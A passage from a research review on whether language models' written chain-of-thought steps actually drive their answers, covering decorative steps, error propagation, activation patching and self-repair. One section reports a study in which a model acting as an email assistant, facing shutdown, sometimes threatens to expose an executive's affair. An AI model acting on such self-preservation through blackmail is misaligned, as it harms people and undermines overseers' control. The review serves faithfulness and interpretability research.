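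$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta(C_{\text{intact}})| + |\Delta(C_{\text{altered}})|\big)$$

Here *q* is the question and *C* is the earlier part of the chain. The researchers keep *C* intact to test whether the model needs the step, and alter the numbers in *C* as well to test whether the step can lead the model to *y*\* without correct earlier steps. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

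The paper calls a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing the step moves the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored above 0.3.

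Some of the low-scoring steps look like careful checking. In one chain, the model finds that the side of an octagon is about 4.142 inches, writes "Wait", and repeats the calculation to more decimal places. Every step of the repeated calculation scored below 0.005.

A step can also score low because it comes too early for the model to answer. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model has to answer after the fourth, its confidence in the right answer may be close to zero whether the fourth step is right or wrong, even if later steps need that result. This could help explain why later steps scored higher on average. The share of steps the model never uses may also be smaller than the share with low scores.

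In one experiment, researchers deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains of thought and had the model answer from what remained. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of its accuracy on MATH, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Some of that loss may come from deleting the sentence that states the answer, which leaves the model no answer to copy.

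Models can learn to leave out some of the low-scoring steps. After training on 300 pruned chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of one-third, although the paper reports it as 66%.

### Sentences that redirect the chain

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning after each change. For every sentence *S*ᵢ in a chain, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence *T*ᵢ in its place. They then compared the final answers:

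$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

*A* is the answer when the original sentence stays, and *A*′ is the answer when the model replaces it. The condition *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

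One test question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430 and leads to the correct answer, 19. Continuations that included sentence 13 were far more likely to end with the correct answer than continuations started just before it. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 didn't reveal this effect, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

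Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had the largest effects on the final answer across 20 chains. Calculations had smaller effects, although theirs were the largest when the model had to answer immediately. A calculation can be essential to the answer and still score low under resampling, because a model that already has a plan will probably redo the calculation if the experimenters remove its first attempt.

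Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but only weakly (average correlation 0.20). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences.

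All 20 chains came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and from ten MATH questions that it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence can easily change the outcome on such questions, so large effects may be less common on other questions.

### Forcing a model to continue from a mistake

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied when a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. They used questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

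In one example, a correct step says that someone buys 3 more apples, so the total is 5 + 3 = 8. The altered step says 7 more apples and a total of 12. The model can respond in three ways:

- **Bypass.** It continues with 8 apples and doesn't mention the mistake.
- **Self-correction.** It points out that the problem says 3, then continues with 8.
- **Error propagation.** It continues with 12 and gets the answer wrong.

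On MMLU and BBH, they instead inserted false statements that, for example, confidently asserted a wrong option or ruled out the correct one. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the error propagated, with the model's original accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
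| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

For all three models, errors propagated more often on benchmarks where the model was less accurate. Errors propagated much less often in the distilled model than in the other two on MMLU and BBH, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on both. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they say taught it to check its work, but this model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. They edited only the steps it wrote after its thinking section, so if the thinking was still in the context, the model could have found the correct values there.

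The classification of cases as bypass or self-correction is unreliable. Among Gemma's continuations that recovered, the share that a language model classified as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. Propagation is easier to identify because the final answer is wrong, though the scoring program made mistakes on BBH. In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, human annotators found 6 with propagated errors, while the program had counted 11. The annotators also found 4 in 27 on MMLU and none in 8 on GSM8K. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but these samples are too small to show how large the differences are.

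### Does difficulty cause the dependence?

The three benchmarks differ in the kind of edit as well as in difficulty, so Jia and Mu made several closer comparisons with Gemma. Each of their five kinds of false statement propagated more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 points. Within MMLU, where all questions have four options and the edits are the same, the rate rose from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma scored 93%, to 49.5% in abstract algebra, where it scored 38%. Jia and Mu consider this last comparison their cleanest evidence.

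They also tried both kinds of edit on an easy and a hard arithmetic task. The figures are percentages of continuations in which the error propagated.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Numerical edits caused errors 16 times as often on multistep arithmetic, the harder task, as on GSM8K. But most of the numerical edits on GSM8K swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus, which rarely caused an error. Edits that changed a number caused errors 8.6% of the time on GSM8K and about seven and a half times as often on multistep arithmetic. The size of the change made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number caused an error 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than doubling it and adding 3.

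Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to all 28,584 of Gemma's continuations, and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because their published rates imply that the model explained only about a tenth of the total variation. The kind of edit still made a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic.

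Lucky guesses may explain part of the effect of difficulty. If a model gets 40% of four-option questions right, many of its correct answers could be guesses, and almost any change to the chain might lead it to guess differently. Rewording the same steps without adding a mistake would show how often this happens. There is some evidence, however, that the models used the false content, because words found only in the altered step reappeared more often in continuations that propagated the error than in those that bypassed it.

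Llama-3.1-8B seems to need written steps on GSM8K, but when one step is wrong it can usually write a correct replacement. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments, it solved most of the problems with a chain of thought and fewer than a tenth without one. When Jia and Mu inserted a mistake into its reasoning, it carried the error forward in only 12.4% of its continuations. They conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but their test doesn't show this, because the model can write new steps after the mistake.

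### Attempts to control the effect by steering

Probes trained on Gemma's internal states around the altered step could predict with up to 86% accuracy whether the error would propagate. Jia and Mu added the direction found by one of these probes to the residual stream while the model wrote its continuation, but this had no visible effect at any strength. None of 726 attempts turned a bypass into an error, and at least 88% of the errors remained at every strength. Random directions gave similar results. When they used eight directions together at the greatest strength, 14 of 57 cases of error propagation changed.

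*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* reports more success. The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average state of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring steps. When an altered step had not changed the model's answer, they added this direction to the step's tokens. On AMC competition problems, this turned 55% of a distilled Qwen model's right answers into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random vector. Subtracting the direction corrected 56% of the wrong answers that altered steps had caused, compared with 27% for a random vector.

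For a Nemotron model on AIME, the reversed direction corrected 91% of the wrong answers, but a random vector corrected 77%, so the evidence for making a model disregard a step is weaker than the 91% suggests. Every figure also comes from the layer that worked best. In the opposite test, which tried to make the model follow an altered step, the researchers counted any wrong answer as a success, even if it wasn't the one the step implied.

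The two studies' results may differ because the model had to answer at once in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, whereas Jia and Mu let theirs keep writing. Steering may affect how strongly a model uses a step in an immediate answer, but not whether it recovers from a mistake over the following sentences. The studies also used different models and found their steering directions in different ways, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

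### Where in the chain the influence lies

Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how a step's influence on the answer varies with its position. Their metric, Normalized Logit Difference Decay, is the drop in the model's confidence in its answer after they corrupt a step, rescaled so that models can be compared. They define the reasoning horizon as the point after which steps have little or negative effect on the answer.

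Ye and colleagues put the horizon, the point after which the steps no longer affect the answer, at 70% to 85% of the chain's length in three families of models. It fell at step 5 of 6 on GSM8K and between steps 9 and 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. On the logic puzzles in PrOntoQA, it ranged from step 11 to step 16 of 16, so for at least one model no steps came after it. For Gemma, the later steps on PrOntoQA worked against the answer. Ye and colleagues also found that the models' internal states continued to follow the logic of the task after the horizon, even though this no longer affected the answer.

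Jia and Mu also found that early steps mattered more. Errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when they changed a step a quarter of the way through, and in 22.5% when the step was three-quarters of the way through. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* found the opposite, with higher average scores for later steps. Differences in method probably explain much of this conflict. An early mistake has more steps to spread through if the model continues writing, but it may have no measurable effect if the model has to answer before it can work out the solution.

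Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to look for idle steps. They estimated when nine models had settled on an answer and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. In the most common kind of disagreement, which they call a confabulated step, the internal estimate barely moved.

Replacing the text of confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The replacement test is stronger evidence that confabulated steps don't contribute to the answer, because the cutting result could be due to position alone. If confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there keeps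 more of the useful reasoning.

### Editing the text or the internal state

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared two ways of changing the same step. Their questions require two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names, and the model writes down the result of each lookup. For every step, they chose a different name that leads to a known final answer. They then either replaced the written name with the new one or left the text alone and patched in the model's internal state for the new name. The change counted as a success only if the model gave exactly that final answer.

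| Model | Text edited (%) | Internal state patched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 54.8 |

Patching random positions in Qwen3-4B produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so its written steps clearly influenced the answer. The rates for patching the written steps are much higher than the share of influential steps in mathematics chains, probably because every written step in this task is a necessary lookup.

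Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, by 11.4 points for Qwen3-4B on matched cases. But patching may understate this dependence, because they changed the state at only one layer, which left the original name in the text and in the states below that layer. Even when they patched the relevant fact in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. Some of the gap may therefore come from incomplete patches.

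Their results on question difficulty also seem to contradict Jia and Mu's. For Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded 75% to 79% of the time, regardless of how many lookups the question required. For Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. They interpret this fall as a sign that a weaker model's steps become mere narration on harder questions.

Differences in scoring could explain much of this conflict. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count a model as depending on an altered step only if it reaches the answer that follows from that step. A model that uses the step but gets a later lookup wrong doesn't count, and Qwen3-1.7B produced a correct, properly formatted chain for only 120 of the 250 original questions. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as a propagated error. As tasks get harder and models make more mistakes, the first measure tends to fall and the second tends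 to rise, even if the models use their steps as much as before.

Text editing results for Qwen3-1.7B support this explanation because they show that the decline is not specific to the internal test. The success rate of text editing stayed 9 to 19 points above the patching rate at every length, so it must have fallen from at least 77% to no more than 49%.

Li, Yang and colleagues report a third result, which seems hard to fit with the others. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, chain of thought tended to raise accuracy most where the text and the internal estimate agreed least. The correlation was −0.42, but it depended heavily on the planning puzzles in ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not significant. Their measure tracks when the answer appears, not whether the model needed the steps. A model could form its answer long before stating it and still have depended on the steps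 it had already written.

### Idle steps and the gain

Suppose a chain has 40 steps, and the model needs four of them to get the right answer. Changing one step at random has a 10% chance of affecting the answer, but removing the whole chain takes away all four necessary steps, so the model gets the question wrong. The average effect of changing a step can therefore be small even when the entire gain depends on the chain.

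Repeated values, like the second "b = 7" in the earlier example, make single steps look even less important. We therefore can't get the effect of the whole chain by adding up the effects of separate edits.

Results on mathematics benchmarks fit this pattern. On MATH, between about 30% and 60% of steps had almost no measurable effect in the three models above, while erasing the whole chain on MATH-500 lowered the scores of Qwen3-32B and three distilled models by more than 50 points. These two results come from different models, which limits the comparison, and editing or erasing steps may itself change how a model answers. The deletion experiment avoids the first problem because it used a single model, Nemotron3-Super-120B. Within the same chains, the model could do without half of the steps but quickly lost accuracy without the most influential ones.

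The third premise is therefore true of many individual steps, but the chain as a whole may still contribute to the answer. A kind of step that has no effect in one chain can also matter in another. For example, checking a correct result changes nothing, but in the question about binary digits, the model rechecked an answer that was wrong.

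## How changing a step can change the mechanism under study

An unchanged answer after an edit doesn't show that the model never used the step, because the model may have corrected the mistake. The edit may also change how the model gets its answer. In the earlier example, the model might normally read the written 7 and go back to the equations only when the 7 has been changed to an 8. The edit would then show how the model handles a faulty step, which may differ from how it handles a correct one.

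Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, using sums of two three-digit numbers. The model may be able to do these sums without written steps, so it isn't obvious in advance whether it relies on them. Their paper, *Schrödinger's CoT*, is a master's project at Brown University that they also submitted to a conference.

### Editing one number in a sum

Kang and colleagues put 256 sums into the same format. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, and continues "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The total then appears twice before the model answers the user.

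The first experiment tested what the model wrote after a number that a step needs was changed. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that uses that number should write 641 instead of 541. Across five kinds of step, the model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time on average.

One of these steps only copies the total from the end of the calculation, yet the model wrote the original total about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in those cases it had found the answer without using the chain. That doesn't follow, because the model could have repeated the last addition using 541 and 5, which were still in the chain.

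In the second experiment, they let the model continue after the edit. They labelled 60 chains by hand, from five sums with edits at 12 positions. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label all 3,072 chains. The figures are percentages.

| What the model did after the edit | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Followed the error to a wrong total | 3.3 | 11.7 |
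| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Calculated with the error, then gave the correct total | 13.3 | 6.0 |

Kang and colleagues read the last two rows as signs that the model was justifying a total it already had. The third row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In their example, the sum is 252 + 175, and the edited chain starts with 252 + 500. The model then subtracts 325 and gets the correct total, 427. It could do this without already having the total, because it only had to know that 500 is 325 more than 175.

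The open corrections are also ambiguous, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have checked the faulty addition, or it may have found that the addition didn't lead to a total it had already worked out. Either way, these corrections are a problem for tests like those of Lanham and colleagues, which record only whether the final answer changes, because the answer can stay the same whether the model corrects a mistake or ignores it.

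### When two copies disagree

The number 511 appears twice in the example, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. Kang and colleagues changed each copy separately and then both together.

| Copy changed | Model wrote the predicted next number (%) |
|---|---|
| First | 9.4 |
| Second | 21.1 |
| Both | 100.0 |

When the copies agreed, the model always used the written value, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is wrong. It seems to have reacted to the mismatch between the copies rather than to the bad arithmetic. Likewise, changing only the last statement of the total never affected the final answer, but changing both statements affected it 99.2% of the time.

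If the model always picked one of the two copies, the first two rates would add up to 100%. They add up to about 31%, so in most cases the original number must have had support from somewhere else. Kang and colleagues think the model calculated it from the two numbers in the question.

These results don't yet show that the edit changed the mechanism. The model may always combine both copies of the value with its own calculation from the question, and use whichever value most of these three sources support. Editing one copy would then leave two sources supporting the original value, while editing both would leave only one.

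### Patching after the early layers

In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues used activation patching on the second copy of the number. They took the state at "611" from another sum, whose chain was consistent with 611, and inserted it into one layer at a time. The model mostly wrote the predicted number when they patched a layer from 5 to 19, and mostly wrote the original number when they patched an earlier or later layer.

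Late patches probably fail because the model has already copied information about the number to later positions. Kang and colleagues propose that early patches fail because the first few layers detect the inconsistency and mark the edited number as unreliable, so the model attends to it less. On this account, a state inserted at layer 10 has no such mark because it went through the early layers in a consistent chain. Patching every layer up to a chosen one gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the mark is in the state of the edited number itself.

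However, the patched state may contain more than the number 611. The other chain had already listed the next number to add, 30, so its state at "611" might also hold the next result, 641. That would make the model more likely to output 641, the predicted number, without changing how much it relies on the step.

### Fixing where the model reads

The fourth experiment tests the proposed shift of attention more directly. Kang and colleagues recorded the attention patterns (the weights of all the heads) from 20 other sums without edits and imposed them on the edited chains. As a control, they imposed patterns from edited versions of the same 20 sums. These are the results when they changed the second copy of the number:

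| Attention pattern | Predicted next number (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1 |
| From edited chains | 14.7 |
| From unedited chains | 73.3 |

When the model's usual pattern was imposed, the edited number went from having a minor influence on the next number to determining it in most cases. This is the best evidence that the edit changes the mechanism, because imposing the usual pattern should have made little difference if the model always weighed the same sources in the same way.

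The effect was less clear for other steps. Patterns from unedited chains generally raised the rate, but for the step that copies the total, both kinds of pattern lowered it. Kang and colleagues suspect that a borrowed pattern partly disrupts the heads' normal function.

In another test, subtracting a direction that other researchers had found to increase backtracking raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions had no meaningful effect. But the states of edited and unedited numbers hardly differed along this direction, so it probably isn't the mark that the early layers are supposed to add.

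*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives some independent support for early detection. A model could detect a disturbance that researchers injected into its first few layers, but not one injected from about layer 15 onwards, apparently because too few layers remained to process it. But Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models were only slightly able to tell when someone had altered their chains. The two findings are compatible if a mismatch can redirect attention without the model being able to report it, and "detection" here need only mean that the mismatch redirects attention.

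### Components that compensate for damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar inside single forward passes. In *The Hydra Effect*, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Some later MLP blocks also lowered the leading token's score less than they normally do. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

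Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual heads in several families of models:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation was usually incomplete, varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the amount lost.

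Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to normalization. Before predicting a token, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head's output tends to reduce that size, so the division amplifies everything that remains. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous one added, even without any intervention. The strength of the cancellation depends on the previous layer's output, so disabling a layer would also remove some of the cancellation. A model can therefore compensate for damage without a special repair mechanism.

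Kang and colleagues describe their result as an extension of this work. A small inconsistency triggered the change even though no component was disabled. The change affected whether the written steps matched the computation.

### Errors in both directions

Compensation can make a step seem unused when the model normally uses it. From the 21.1% alone, we would conclude that GPT-OSS-20B mostly ignores the number it has just written, but the result with its usual attention suggests that it mostly relies on that number. Such errors make the non-causal argument look stronger than it is.

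An edit can also make an unused step look important by making the text so strange that the strangeness alone changes the model's answer. Researchers can reduce this risk by counting only answers that follow from the edited step, as Kang and colleagues and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane do. Even then, the intervention might make the model compute the answer in a way it normally doesn't, and Kang and colleagues cite work in which this happened with internal states. The same objection applies to their own remedies, because no ordinary input combines an edited number with attention weights borrowed from another sum. The 73.3% may therefore overstate how much the model normally relies on the step.

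The choice of edit doesn't always matter this much. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares four ways of changing a single step: deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and substituting an average internal state. The four gave highly correlated results. But if the model compensates for all of them in the same way, they could agree even though they all underestimate a step's importance.

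### Replacement sentences from the model itself

Another remedy is to use only text that the model could plausibly have written at that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down, and it sometimes threatens to expose the affair.

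Researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into a model's chain of thought. They wrote some by hand and took others from other chains. They also had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail, while some kinds of sampled sentence reduced the rate by up to 100%.

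The sampled sentences may have worked better because they were more specific. "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea the model has just proposed, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. The advantage also depended on the task, as these percentages for the text around each insertion show:

| Sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
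|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Sampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

On mathematics problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than sampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

Sampling can't replace every edit. A model that adds correctly will almost never write 611 as the sum of 111 and 400, so we can't use sampled text to find out whether 541 depends on the written 511. Sampling also takes a lot of compute; Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

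Even after a natural replacement, the model may express the deleted idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until it stayed away, and calculated importance only from continuations in which it never returned:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier importance formula, except that the condition now covers every later sentence *T*ⱼ. With the earlier measure, all kinds of sentence in the blackmail chains looked about equally important. With the new measure, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, and sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The measure itself may partly explain why the planning sentences mattered more, since a chain that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail.

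Macar and colleagues also used chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written when its prompt included a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose chains that didn't mention the hint and gave the opening sentences to the same model without the hint. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So the text can influence the answer even when it contains no obvious mistake for the model to repair.

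### Beyond easy addition

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers with a second prompt, but that test also used GPT-OSS-20B and addition. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed their text edits much more often, which they attribute to its heavy training on mathematics.

They expect models to compensate on harder problems too, because each step is still easy to redo. That is plausible for a single addition, but a model can recover the original value only if it has another way to get it. On problems too long to solve in one forward pass, the written steps may be its only way to reach the final answer. Compensation also seems limited on some non-arithmetic tasks, since Qwen3-4B usually followed Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's edits to its chains of lookups.

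The evidence that models rewrite or correct altered text covers several models and many kinds of task. The evidence that attention shifts away from an edited step is much narrower, because Kang and colleagues froze attention in only one model, on tasks no harder than three-digit addition.
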